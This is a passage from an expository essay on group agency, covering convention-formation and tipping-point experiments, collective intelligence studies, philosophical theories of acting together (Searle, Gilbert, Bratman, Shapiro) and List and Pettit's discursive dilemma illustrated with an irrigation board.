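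In a severe drought, the Valencian officials suspend the usual order and give water first to the crops that need it most. The imaginary farmers who kept opening their gates on the old days while half the crop died had no way to do this. A procedure for setting aside the normal rules is much closer to Pettit's plan for making plans, so an irrigation community like Valencia's is a plausible candidate for a group agent. Ostrom, however, was studying why some shared resources survive when others are ruined.

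Elinor Ostrom drew eight design principles from her case studies of communities that manage shared resources. They include clear boundaries around the resource and its users, monitors who answer to the users, graduated sanctions, and rules that most of the people affected can help change. Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found the principles well supported. Case studies can show that such arrangements last under real pressures, which laboratory games cannot, but they are worse at isolating causes. For example, communities whose members already trust one another may find it easier both to maintain their canals and to set up good courts, so the courts may not be why the canals are well kept.

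### Correcting someone else's mistake

People start enforcing rules in early childhood. In a study that Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello published in 2008, an adult taught two- and three-year-olds a new game, and a puppet then joined in and broke the rules. In a control condition, the puppet did the same thing in a context where it was not a mistake. Children of both ages objected or tried to correct the puppet more often when it had broken a rule, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. The rules were arbitrary, and the children had only just learned them and had nothing to gain from the puppet following them.

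Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues reported a larger study in 2022, with 376 children aged five to eight from eight societies. The children learned how to sort objects in a game and then watched another child apparently doing it wrong. Children in all eight societies often intervened, but how often they did so, and whether they protested in words or used gestures, varied. Their interventions also predicted whether the other child would switch to their rule. Readiness to enforce conventions therefore appears to be widespread, though culture shapes how children express it.

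Tomasello's theory of human cooperation is based partly on experiments with children. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) describes the theory as having two stages. In the first, early humans learned to hunt with particular partners towards a common goal, and came to recognise standards for each role that applied to whoever filled it. In the second, much later, as groups grew too large for everyone to know everyone else, people learned to act on standards they assumed every member of their culture knew. A child who corrects a stranger's way of playing fits the second stage, because the child treats the rule as applying to everyone.

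Tomasello contrasts this with the way chimpanzees hunt monkeys. They spread out and block the prey's escape, and may look like a team. But once one catches the monkey, each tries to take all of it, and the strongest usually gets the most. On Tomasello's reading, each chimpanzee wanted the monkey for itself, and they had no more of a shared goal than people who run to the same shelter in a storm. Groups of people may also coordinate in ways that look purposeful from outside without having a common purpose. Tomasello's account of how these abilities evolved is harder to test than the experimental findings, because nobody can observe the hunters of two million years ago.

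### How a convention starts

Lewis assumed that a population could arrive at a convention by precedent, without anyone planning it. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) observed this in groups of 24 people playing an online game. Everyone saw a picture of the same face, and in each round two players tried to give it the same name without consulting each other. Both earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Each player then saw what the partner had typed and moved on to another partner. The players could type any name they liked, so they had many more options than the two diners choosing a restaurant.

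The outcome depended on who met whom. In one arrangement, the players formed a ring and met only their four nearest neighbours. In another, each had four partners picked at random from the group. Clusters of players agreed on a name for the face fairly quickly in both arrangements, but each cluster then kept its own name. Pairs never matched more than about three-quarters of the time, and only a third of the players on average adopted the most popular name.

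In the third arrangement, any player could meet any other. Players rarely met the same partner twice, so they could not form private agreements and did worse at first. But this mixing also stopped rival clusters from forming. More than 60 per cent of the group was using one name by round 12, and everyone was using it by about round 22. When Centola and Baronchelli doubled the group size to 48, again only the freely mixing players converged on a single name.

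Nobody in these groups was trying to get everyone to agree, and the players had no reward for it. They did not even know how many other people were taking part, so the result falls slightly short of a convention by Lewis's strict definition, which requires common knowledge of what the whole population does. It still clearly shows that uniform behaviour across a group can come from people who are each trying only to match their next partner. A group of 48 strangers can all end up typing the same name without ever choosing it as a group.

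### How a minority overturns one

A convention that sustains itself should be hard to change, because anyone who abandons it alone loses money. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, used the same naming game to find out how many dissenters it takes to overturn one. They recruited 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30, in which any two members could be paired, and let each group settle on a name. Then they added confederates who promoted a different name.

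In each of the five pairs of groups, one group had a committed minority of less than 25 per cent and the other had one of between 25 and 31 per cent. The smaller minorities all failed, the largest of them at 21 per cent, and on average only 6 per cent of the ordinary players in those groups were using the new name at the end. All five larger minorities won over most of the ordinary players. In one pair, the successful minority had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

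Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold of about this size from a simple model in which people remember their last dozen or so meetings and use whichever name would have earned them the most. A small calculation helps explain why the change is so abrupt. Suppose someone remembers 12 meetings and switches if more than half of her partners used the new name. If 15 per cent of the people she meets are confederates and nobody else has switched yet, the chance that she switches is about 1 in 1,500. If 25 per cent are confederates, it is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches makes the new name slightly more common in everyone else's memory, so with enough early converts it keeps spreading.

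Centola and his co-authors warned that they did not expect the 25 per cent threshold to be universal, but the figure has become better known than the warning. In their own model, the threshold rises as people's memories get longer. Their players also cared only about matching. A real convention may have emotional defenders, although the model predicted that a moderate bias towards the established name would raise the threshold only a little. A survey by Michele Gelfand and colleagues, described in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), likewise concluded that tipping points are common but that their size depends on the group's structure and how its members think.

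Estimates of the minority needed to change a convention vary much more outside the laboratory. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), which is mainly about naming games among AI agents, cites proposed thresholds of 30 to 40 per cent for gender conventions in corporate leadership, and reports of minorities as small as 0.3 per cent setting off linguistic and social changes. *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) generalises an earlier model to allow for the smaller figures. Researchers who look back at successful changes can miss the many small minorities that achieved nothing, whereas the experimenters in the naming game also recorded the failures.

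When a group's convention tipped in these experiments, the ordinary players had changed only their guesses about what the next person would type, though people may well say that the group had changed its mind. Players would abandon the old name just as readily whether or not they had ever heard a reason for preferring the new one.

### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this with a general factor of intelligence. Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for something similar in groups. In two studies published in 2010, 699 people worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and making joint moral judgements. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. The groups' general factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence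 of their members, or to that of the most intelligent member. It was higher in groups with more women, and in groups whose members were better at reading emotions or took more equal turns in conversation.

If this is right, groups have a measurable trait that is not simply the sum of the same trait in their members, which counts against the summative view. But several researchers have disputed the finding. In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people in three studies and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. The number of women and the pattern of turn-taking did not have the predicted effects. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined the published data and argued that it gave little support to a general factor.

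Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others replied in 2021 with a pooled analysis of 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor that predicted how groups did on further tasks. How the members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. Their dataset was much larger than any of the critics', although several of the researchers had helped to develop the idea. The factor seems likely to be real, but its independence from members' ability is less settled than the 2010 paper suggested.

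Neither side was testing for group agency. The experimenters gave the groups their goals, and the groups broke up when the session ended. A trait like this could indicate how well a group would pursue a goal if it had one. But a group of strangers might score highly and still have no shared plan for the following week, just like the people who formed a human chain at the beach.

### When people see a mind in a group

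Some psychologists and philosophers have asked what makes people talk about groups as though they had minds. In a 2008 paper, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz had people rate how natural various sentences about a company sounded. People were comfortable saying that Acme Corp. intended to release a product or believed that its profits would rise, but found it odd to say that Acme was experiencing great joy or getting depressed. Saying that the company was upset about a court ruling sounded acceptable, but saying that it was *feeling* upset sounded less so. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily ascribe beliefs and intentions to groups, but not conscious experience.

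Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery objected that the sentences differed in other ways, such as how much they told the reader about the company's situation. Then, in 2010, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian compared students in the United States and Hong Kong, and found that those in Hong Kong were more willing to attribute experiences to groups. This suggests that people's reluctance to say a company has feelings is at least partly cultural. The finding that people readily say a company has plans has held up better.

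In 2014, Adrianna Jenkins and colleagues tested whether people who say a company believes something are just describing its employees. Participants sometimes ascribed a mental state to a group while declining to ascribe it to any of its members, which would be inconsistent if they meant only that most of the members were in that state. In a second experiment, brain regions that people use to think about other people's minds were about as active when participants thought about groups as when they thought about individuals, so people apparently use the same mental processes for both. They also use these processes, at times, for cars that won't start and for moving shapes on a screen, so finding it natural to say that a company wants something is only weak evidence that it does.

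## Philosophical accounts of acting together

Two strangers who happen to be walking down a street at the same pace, a metre apart, are acting in parallel, even if they deftly avoid bumping into each other. Two friends out for a walk are acting together, though a passer-by might not see any difference. Philosophers have argued since the late 1980s about what the difference is, including whether people who act together must owe each other anything.

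*A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert 2022) uses the example of José and Marta walking to the bank. Most philosophers would look in their minds for the difference between walking together and merely walking side by side. *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly* (Butterfill and Sinigaglia 2022) describes a broad consensus, after four decades of research, that acting jointly depends on some special state of the people involved, which many call a shared intention. There is no consensus on what that state is.

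### Searle and the we-intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes the philosopher John Searle's comparison of two groups of people in a park. In the first, everyone runs to a central shelter when it starts to rain. In the second, a dance troupe makes the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are doing something together. Since the movements are the same, Searle concluded that the difference must lie in what people intend. Each person in the first group intends to run to the shelter. Each dancer intends this too, but only because of a further intention that she might express as "we are performing the piece".

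Searle called the intention people have when they act together a we-intention, and held that it can't be built out of ordinary intentions and beliefs. He was arguing against a 1988 proposal by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller. On their view, roughly, Marta has a we-intention to take a walk with José if she intends to do her part, believes the walk can succeed, and believes that she and José both believe this. Searle replied with the example of a class of business school graduates who all accept Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand. Each intends to help humanity by pursuing his own interests and believes that the others are doing the same. They seem to meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions, yet they go their separate ways and don't cooperate.

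For Searle, a we-intention exists in one person's head and doesn't depend on anyone else. José could think "we are walking to the bank" even if the woman beside him were a stranger or a hallucination. José and Marta could therefore each have a we-intention without sharing an intention, for example if he means the two of them to go to the bank and she means them to go to the park. Searle did not explain how their intentions have to fit together, and a we-intention doesn't oblige either of them to keep walking.

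### Gilbert: what the walkers owe each other

Gilbert starts from what happens when Marta and José's walk goes wrong. If he suddenly stops halfway, she can demand an explanation and tell him off, which a bystander has no obvious standing to do. If he announces that he is going home, she may feel that he should have asked her first. People can agree to waive these claims on each other. In Gilbert's example, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and strolls along with him for as long as it suits them both. Patty can stop when she likes, because they both understand the walk that way.

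Gilbert also thinks that José and Marta could be walking to the bank together even if neither wants to get there. Marta might plan to start a quarrel halfway there, and José might plan to complain about his knee. Getting to the bank would still be their collective goal and would still give each of them a reason to keep going.

Gilbert explains all this by a joint commitment. José and Marta make one when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the other, and this is common knowledge between them. They must then pursue the goal "as a body", acting so that their combined behaviour resembles that of a single person with that goal. Since they made the commitment together, they can cancel it only together, and each has the authority to hold the other to it. Gilbert calls people with such a commitment a "plural subject".

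On Gilbert's account, any two people who do something together create a small set of rights and duties of their own. These obligations are not moral ones. If José and Marta are walking to the bank to rob it, each owes it to the other to keep walking, although morally they should both go home. The obligations are also not social norms in Bicchieri's sense, since José and Marta could owe each other this in a town where nobody else cared how walks ended.

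### Bratman: plans that fit together

Michael Bratman thinks people can act together without any such duties. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, begins with the way one person plans. Someone who intends to visit her sister in Boston next month has to work out how to get there, must not buy a ticket to Paris for the same days, and shouldn't reopen the question without new information. These are norms of rationality, and they apply to anyone with a plan, even a hermit. Bratman's claim is that the same norms will keep José and Marta together if their intentions have the right content. He gives five conditions, which for this walk would be:

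1. Each intends that the two of them walk to the bank.
2. Each intends that they do so partly because the other intends it too. José can't satisfy this by dragging Marta there.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other on the way. If he prefers the river path and she prefers the high street, they have to settle on a route.
4. Each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal.
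5. All of this is out in the open between them.

Suppose José intends that he and Marta both reach the bank, but she is struggling with a heavy bag of coins. He has to help her or find some other way for them to get there, just as someone who intends to fly to Boston has to find a flight. If he wanders off instead, Bratman would call him irrational. Whether he has also wronged Marta depends on other things, such as whether he made her a promise. Bratman points out that admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness as a virtue, could insist that they owed each other nothing and still play together in a string quartet.

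The two accounts differ over the walkers who secretly hope not to arrive. José with his bad knee and Marta with her quarrel don't intend that they reach the bank, so they fail Bratman's first condition. Bratman claims only that his conditions are enough for acting together, not that every case must meet them. He can therefore allow that the pair are walking together, but he would need another explanation of why, which Gilbert's account already provides. The quartet favours Bratman's account, since the players keep time by listening to one another and need not think about what they owe. The quartet seems the more telling case for explaining how people manage to coordinate, because the players coordinate very closely without depending on a sense of duty.

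### Tuomela and the group's reasons

Tuomela later moved away from the analysis that Searle had criticised. He distinguished acting in the "I-mode", for reasons of one's own, from acting in the "we-mode", for a reason that belongs to the group and all its members share. José is in the I-mode if he walks with Marta because he enjoys her company. He is in the we-mode if he goes because the two of them, as a pair, have money to pay in before closing time. Acting in the we-mode resembles team reasoning, in which each person asks what "we" should do. The group's reason is also a standard for each member, so José would fall short as a member if he dawdled because he felt like it.

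This looks too strong as a general account of acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of legislators from rival parties who pass a law together, each for reasons that the other finds unacceptable. Likewise, José and Marta can walk to the bank together even if he is going to deposit his savings and she is going to withdraw hers because she thinks the bank is about to collapse.

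### Circularity, coercion and small children

Critics have asked whether each account explains acting together or assumes it. If José intends that he and Marta walk *together*, defining acting together in terms of his intention seems circular. Bratman avoids this by requiring only that José intend that they both walk to the bank, which two strangers could do without acting together. The cooperation comes from Bratman's other conditions.

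Tuomela and Miller's early account has more trouble avoiding circularity. If Marta's "part" is just to walk at a certain speed, she could intend to do her part and also to trip José. If it is her part in a joint walk, the account assumes the joint action it is meant to explain. Gilbert's critics argue that two people who express their readiness to each other are already doing something together. She might answer that each can express it separately, with a nod for instance, though each nod has to mean something to the other person. Searle avoids circularity by not defining we-intentions, but this leaves them unexplained.

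Suppose José is Marta's boss and threatens to sack her unless she walks to the bank with him. Gilbert holds that people can have a joint commitment even if one of them coerced the other into it. Marta would then owe it to José to keep going, although she might be morally justified in running off. Bratman lists coercion and serious deception among the hard cases for the view that sharing an intention always creates obligations. He can say that Marta shares the intention and owes José nothing. On either account, a coerced walk can be something they do together, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that if one person's motive is manipulative enough, it may no longer be plausible that they are sharing anything.

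Two three-year-olds who walk hand in hand to the swings also seem to be acting together. Stephen Butterfill has objected that Bratman cannot explain what very young children do, because they don't yet understand other minds well enough to have intentions about each other's intentions. Bratman can reply that most of what his conditions describe may be implicit, showing up only as a readiness to adjust to the other person and annoyance at having failed to. He also allows that other psychological mechanisms might play the same role. This second reply is safer, but it means the children's walk needs a different explanation. Butterfill and Sinigaglia look for an account of acting jointly that is neutral about the mental mechanism.

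Gilbert's account faces a version of the same objection, since a joint commitment requires common knowledge and some understanding of what partners owe each other. Three-year-olds protested when a puppet broke the rules of a game, which makes it slightly more plausible that children that young have such an understanding, although they were defending a rule rather than a partnership.

### Walkers who don't care

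These accounts apply better to a pair of friends than to a company. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) limited his theory to small groups with nobody in charge, such as two people walking together, and excluded cases like a school trip led by a teacher.

One obstacle to extending Bratman's account to large groups comes from a puzzle David Velleman raised. To intend something is to settle that it will happen, but José can't settle whether he and Marta will walk to the bank, since that is partly up to her. Bratman answers that José can intend it if he can safely predict that she will go along, just as someone can intend to spend the afternoon sunbathing if the forecast is good. José can predict this because he knows that her intention depends on his. In a large organisation, however, people's intentions can't depend on one another like this. Shapiro (2011),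 in *Massively Shared Agency*, points out that most Microsoft employees don't know that most of the others exist.

Shapiro's main objection is that many members of large organisations don't care whether the organisation succeeds. He imagines that Abel pays Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he says. Abel tells Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker replies that he doesn't care, because he will get his money anyway. Evidently Baker never intended that the two of them paint the house. Yet if Charlie changes his mind and stays, Shapiro says, they will have intentionally painted it together.

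Two people can do a job together even if neither cares whether it gets done. Suppose an irrigation association hires José and Marta to patrol its canal every night. He carries the lamp, and she writes down which gates are open. Each gets a fixed wage, whether or not the other turns up. If José went home at midnight, Marta wouldn't mind and would keep taking notes as best she could. Neither cares whether anyone patrols the canal, but while both are there, they are patrolling it together.

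Shapiro thinks such cases count against Gilbert too, because the people in them have no commitment to act "as a body". Gilbert could reply that José and Marta joined a more general commitment when they took the job. On her account, people can commit themselves in advance to whatever a certain person or procedure decides, and they don't have to know one another. But a bored night guard who works only for the wages probably hasn't expressed readiness for such a commitment.

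On Shapiro's account, José and Marta share a plan. A large group shares a plan if someone designed it so that the members could do something together by following it, and if most of them accept it. To accept it, Marta must be committed to doing her part and to letting José do his, but she doesn't need to know the rest of the plan. The group acts together if its members intentionally do their parts, resolve their conflicts peacefully and openly, and succeed as a result, and if all of this is common knowledge. Two friends on a walk are a special case because they have to make up most of the plan themselves, so they have to care about the outcome.

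This is a much broader sense of "together" than the ordinary one. Shapiro even says that two children act together when they tidy a room because a parent asked them to, each hoping the other will ignore the request and look bad. But he doesn't think a bookkeeper in Omaha and a line installer in Los Angeles work together just because AT&T employs them both. He prefers to say that they participate in the same activity.

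People who don't care about the result need more detailed instructions, and they often need someone to settle their disputes. Shapiro illustrates authority with the example of friends who sail from New York to Nova Scotia. They had failed to coordinate during storms on an earlier trip, so this time they appoint a captain. When she gives an order, the crew drop any plans that conflict with it, so they don't have to negotiate in rough seas.

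Her authority ends if she leaves. If the crew instead agreed to obey whoever met some condition, such as having the most experience, the captaincy would be an office that survives a change of captain. Rules can also determine what counts as a decision. When a bank manager stamps a loan application "Approved", the application is approved whatever the manager was thinking. On the canal, the farmers don't have to find out what each committee member privately wants if they accept a rule that the committee's signed decisions count.

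### Bratman's institutions

Bratman takes up the same problem in another work of 2022, his book *Shared and Institutional Agency*. It deals with organisations of many kinds, and the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Books in Brief* mentions religious congregations, small businesses and city councils. Roth (2023), in *Shared and Institutional Agency*, a review that shares the book's title, explains that Bratman doesn't treat an institution as a walk for two on a vast scale. The committee may share an intention, and so may a repair crew, but the association as a whole usually does not. (Kirk Ludwig, by contrast, holds that all members of an institution are agents of whatever it does.)

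In Bratman's account, social rules hold the parts of a group together. He takes his idea of a social rule from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. People have a rule, and not just a habit, when they treat a pattern of behaviour as a standard and criticise themselves and others for falling short of it. Bratman thinks that treating something as a standard means having a policy of conforming to it, which is a kind of general intention. His social rules are close to Bicchieri's social norms, but he emphasises people's intentions where she emphasises their expectations of one another.

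Not everyone has to have the policy. Each rule has a "kernel" of people who share it and a "penumbra" of others who comply for their own reasons. The kernel for the canal's rule about turns might be the committee and most of the older farmers. José is in the penumbra because he helps to enforce the rule only for his wages, and so is a newcomer who keeps to her day only to avoid a scolding. In effect, Bratman concedes Shapiro's point about people who don't care, but he still needs a core of people who intend to uphold the rule.

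Rules of procedure can settle disputes within an association. Suppose an irrigation association's repair crew wants the canal empty in April, but the water judge has already allotted turns for that month. A rule might send the dispute to the committee. The decision such a procedure produces works much like an intention. Once the committee has voted to replace the sluice gate, for example, the treasurer looks for the money and nobody signs a contract to patch the old one. Bratman concludes that the association itself can literally intend things, although he doesn't think it is a rational subject in the way a person is.

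Roth asks why Bratman still needs shared intentions. If people in the penumbra, who don't share the policy behind a rule, comply for strategic reasons, one could try to explain everyone's compliance that way, as Guala hopes to do. But someone has to change the rules when they stop working, and people who share the policy have more reason to do this than people who are only coping with the rule.

Roth also wonders how far the theory can explain institutions that outlive their members. A Valencian farmer today shares no intention with the irrigators who met in 1435. Bratman's view suggests that, unless she and her neighbours have adopted the old rules as their own, she is coping with her ancestors' institution rather than taking part in it. Shapiro can explain such institutions more easily, because an office-holder's orders can stay in force after he has gone if people accept a plan that requires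 them to keep following those orders until a successor repeals them.

### Shared policies without shared values

If people can act together for different reasons, they may not need shared values. In earlier work on "shared valuing," Bratman argued that members of a group can share a policy about how much weight to give considerations when they decide together, even though they disagree about what is good.

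The committee of five might have a policy for droughts that counts the loss of trees at twice its market value. One member supports it because orchards take years to regrow, and another because his grandfather planted half of them. A third thinks trees deserve no special treatment, but she accepts the policy because the committee could not release water in time if it reopened the argument in every drought. One dry week, the last of the water could save either lemon trees worth 4,000 euros or onions worth 6,000. Left to herself, she would save the onions. Under the policy the trees count as 8,000, so she votes for the trees, and she would object if a colleague ignored the policy when it went against him.

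These five share a norm about how to decide, but no value that favours trees. Each needs some reason to follow the norm, and their reasons can conflict. The farmers outside the committee may not know about the policy. A group can therefore act together without shared values if enough of its members follow common rules for making decisions and settling disputes. Two people on a walk may need even less, since on Bratman's account they can walk together without a social norm if their intentions fit together.

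Shared values can still make it easier to agree on a policy. If one member had thought that watering orchards was wicked, the five might never have settled on a weight for trees. Bratman argues that groups with deep moral disagreements can share a policy, but his argument leaves open how often they do.

### No third walker

None of these philosophers needs a third agent, made up of José and Marta, to explain how the two walk to the bank together. Searle explicitly rejected such an agent, and Bratman builds shared intentions out of personal ones. Gilbert asks only that José and Marta behave as a single person would, though her term "plural subject" sounds more like a further being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*, she disavows any entity over and above the individuals, and the term is best read as a claim about their special rights and obligations.

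Even if José and Marta made up a larger agent, that alone would not show that they were walking together. The main Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of a graduate student whose physics grant exists because the United States wants to win the space race. He belongs to the country, but he cares only about his career and his mortgage. If the country is an agent, he can be part of it without being committed to what it is doing.

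Bratman's institutions come closer to being agents in their own right. *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism* (2023) interprets his book as a theory that explains real institutional agents in individualistic terms but gives them only a narrow range of mental states. These agents can even act for no reason, as when members vote for the same gate on grounds that contradict one another. Roth doubts that a state with so few other attitudes around it counts as an intention just because it functions like one. Another critique, *Bratman on institutional agency*, finds no plausible account in the book of what an institution believes or of its evidence and reasons for those beliefs.

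That gap matters under List's definition, which requires an agent to represent how things are as well as pursue goals. Bratman can point to many connected beliefs behind the association's decisions, but those beliefs belong to the farmers. If the association can intend to replace its gate without having its own view about whether the old one leaks, it is not yet an agent in List's sense.

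## How a group can hold consistent judgements of its own

A group can form a view on a single question, such as whether its gate leaks, by voting. But when it votes on several questions that bear on one another, the majority's answers may be inconsistent, even if every voter has thought the matter through. The best-known argument that some groups have attitudes of their own starts from what a group has to do to avoid such inconsistency.

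### Three people and a silted canal

Suppose the irrigation association's committee lets a board of three, Ana, Bruno and Clara, decide whether to dredge the canal. They agree that the association should dredge if, and only if, the canal will otherwise silt up this winter and dredging would prevent it. Ana thinks both conditions hold. Bruno expects the canal to silt up, but he thinks dredging would fail because the soft banks would slide back in. Clara has seen dredging work, but she expects the autumn floods to flush the canal clear this year.

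| | Will the canal silt up? | Would dredging prevent it? | Should we dredge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Bruno | yes | no | no |
| Clara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three members is consistent, but the judgements their majority reaches are not. The board has voted that the canal will silt up, that dredging would prevent it, and that the association should not dredge. A farmer who read the minutes would find no reason for the decision not to dredge.

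This is the discursive dilemma. A different majority supports each premise. Ana and Bruno expect silt, Ana and Clara believe dredging will work, and only Ana accepts both. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already noticed this pattern in courts. Two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and two may find that the defendant's conduct would have breached it, though only one judge thinks the defendant is liable.

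A majority can even support every premise for a conclusion that nobody accepts. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, imagine workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. If there are three workers and each rejects a different premise, every premise passes by two votes to one, but all three workers vote against the guard.

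The dilemma may be unlikely on any one occasion. If Ana, Bruno and Clara were each equally likely to hold any of the four possible pairs of views about silt and dredging, independently of one another, it would arise in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9 per cent. But a group that lasts keeps adding to the judgements it has to keep consistent. Pettit gives the example of a political party whose members vote in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they vote on the rest of the budget. If the budget has to balance, the first two votes have already ruled out spending more on the rest, but a majority may well want to. Pettit concludes that any group that deliberates about how to pursue a purpose will meet the dilemma sooner or later.

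### Why no voting rule avoids it

One might hope that a cleverer rule than majority voting would do better. List and Pettit proved that no rule can, if it has to meet three conditions that look quite modest:

1. Universal domain: the rule works whatever the members think, as long as each member's own judgements are in good logical order.
2. Anonymity: the rule treats members alike, so the result would be the same if any of them swapped views.
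3. Systematicity: the rule treats questions alike. The group's answer to each question depends only on how the members answer that question, and it depends on their answers in the same way every time.

Someone's judgements are in "good logical order" if they are complete, consistent and deductively closed. They are complete if, for every claim under discussion, she accepts either the claim or its denial. They are consistent if she never accepts both. They are deductively closed if she accepts every claim under discussion that follows from others she accepts. By the theorem, no rule that meets the three conditions can guarantee that a group's judgements are in good logical order, even if every member's are. The result applies to any group of two or more people who have to judge two separate claims and also whether both are true.

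The board's case shows why. If a rule treats all members alike and all questions alike, its verdict on a claim can depend only on how many members accept it. Two members accept that the canal will silt up, two accept that dredging would prevent it, and two (Bruno and Clara) accept that these claims are not both true. The board must therefore accept all three claims or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the first two claims are both true, because it has not accepted that they aren't. It must then accept that the canal will silt up, but it has already declined to accept that claim. This holds whether the rule requires one vote, two or three.

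A fourth member who agreed with Ana would create a tie, with two people accepting that both claims are true and two denying it. The board would then have to accept both that statement and its denial, or neither. Adding more members who alternately reject both claims and accept both extends the proof to larger groups. Because the rule has to work whatever the members think, one failure is enough to reject it.

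### What the board can give up

Real groups manage to act on their judgements. According to List and Pettit, they do it by giving up one of the three conditions or by accepting judgements that fall short of good logical order.

Ana, Bruno and Clara could talk until their views converge, though they don't have to agree on everything. List proved that majority voting gives consistent results whenever an odd number of people can line up from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes all stand to one side of those who say no. If Clara came to doubt that dredging works, the order Ana, Bruno, Clara would meet this condition. The majority would then share all of Bruno's views, because he stands in the middle: the canal will silt up, dredging would be useless, and the association should save its money. With their current views, no order works, and discussion is not guaranteed to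 produce one.

The board could instead require more than a simple majority to accept a claim. With three connected questions, requiring more than two-thirds ensures consistency. Among the association's forty farmers, that means at least 27 votes, so at most 13 farmers can dissent from each accepted claim, making at most 39 dissents across three claims. At least one farmer must therefore accept all three, and since that farmer is consistent, the claims are too. On a board of three, however, more than two-thirds means everyone. Ana, Bruno and Clara do not all agree on any of the questions, so the board would have no view about silt, dredging or what to do.

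Voting only on the premises gives a definite answer. The board votes that the canal will silt up and that dredging would prevent it, so it dredges. This breaks the third condition, because the board no longer decides whether to dredge by having its members vote on that question. It also means that the board dredges even though two out of three members think it pointless. People who believe that groups should decide by reasoned debate may still dislike this. Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that their ideal is ambiguous, because members could debate the premises thoroughly and then vote on either the premises or the conclusion.

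It isn't always clear which claims are the premises, either. Bruno may be surer that dredging would waste money than about the banks, and he could reason from the waste back to a view about the banks. Members of a majority also often have quite different reasons for their votes, and then they have no shared premises to vote on.

Another method is to take the questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers bind later ones. The answer to the last question then follows logically from the board's earlier answers.

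| Question the board reaches last | Silt? | Would dredging prevent it? | Dredge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should we dredge? | yes | yes | yes |
| Would dredging prevent it? | yes | no | no |
| Will the canal silt up? | no | yes | no |

The three rows match the opinions of Ana, Bruno and Clara. Whoever draws up the agenda can therefore choose whose opinion becomes the board's. If the questions come up months apart, this may happen by accident. In the last row, the board officially expects a clear canal, so it may put nothing aside for ruined crops, even though two of its three members expect silt.

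The board could also delegate its judgements to one member. They will then be consistent because that member's are, and the association will dredge if the board picks Ana but not if it picks Clara. Either way, the board stops using what the other two members know about the banks or the floods. A milder version lets one person decide only when the votes conflict, subject to appeal. List and Pettit think company directors have roughly this sort of authority, which shareholders can revolt against. Pettit notes that a group that delegates everything to a single ruler might really be one agent who has got other people to carry out her wishes.

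Pettit calls a straw-vote procedure the easiest fix. Members vote on each question as it arises and check the result against their earlier votes. They adopt the result if it fits; otherwise they identify the smallest set of votes that conflict and discuss which to drop. The board would adopt its first two votes and then stop at the vote against dredging. Clara might then produce flood records that persuade Ana, and they would drop the vote about silt. The procedure doesn't dictate an outcome, and it may not produce one. If nobody gives way, Pettit says, the group has failed and might have to dissolve. Someone could help by listing the four consistent combinations of answers for the members to choose from, but here Ana, Bruno and Clara would presumably each choose the one that matches their own views.

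Finally, the board could accept the contradiction. List and Pettit doubt that such irrational judgements could guide action, and it is hard to see what instructions Ana could give the dredging crew.

### A norm of consistency

Suppose the board votes on the premises and resolves to dredge. Bruno, as treasurer, has to pay for it, and Clara has to let the barge past her gate. Both think the dredging is a waste of money. The procedure achieves something only if they cooperate anyway. They therefore have to accept a rule that the association's judgements stay consistent over time, even when most members disagree with a particular judgement.

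This rule could easily be a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. Bruno has little reason to defer to a judgement he thinks mistaken unless he expects Ana to do the same when she loses. He will also defer more readily if he knows the others think he should. If members deferred only when they liked the result, each decision would follow whichever majority formed that day, and the contradictions would return.

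A group's members don't have to value consistency for its own sake, because outsiders can punish inconsistency. A party that promised lower taxes and more spending on everything would, in Pettit's phrase, become a "laughing-stock". Opinion polls may find that a majority of the public supports each of these policies, but nobody can fairly reproach the public for it, because the public has no practice of checking its opinions against one another and each person polled may be consistent.

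A group could technically satisfy the rule by abandoning an old judgement whenever a new vote contradicted it. Pettit thinks nobody could take such a group seriously. A group may revoke a judgement now and then, but its past judgements usually have to prevail. The association therefore needs its members, including those who voted the other way and those who joined since, to treat last year's decisions as binding.

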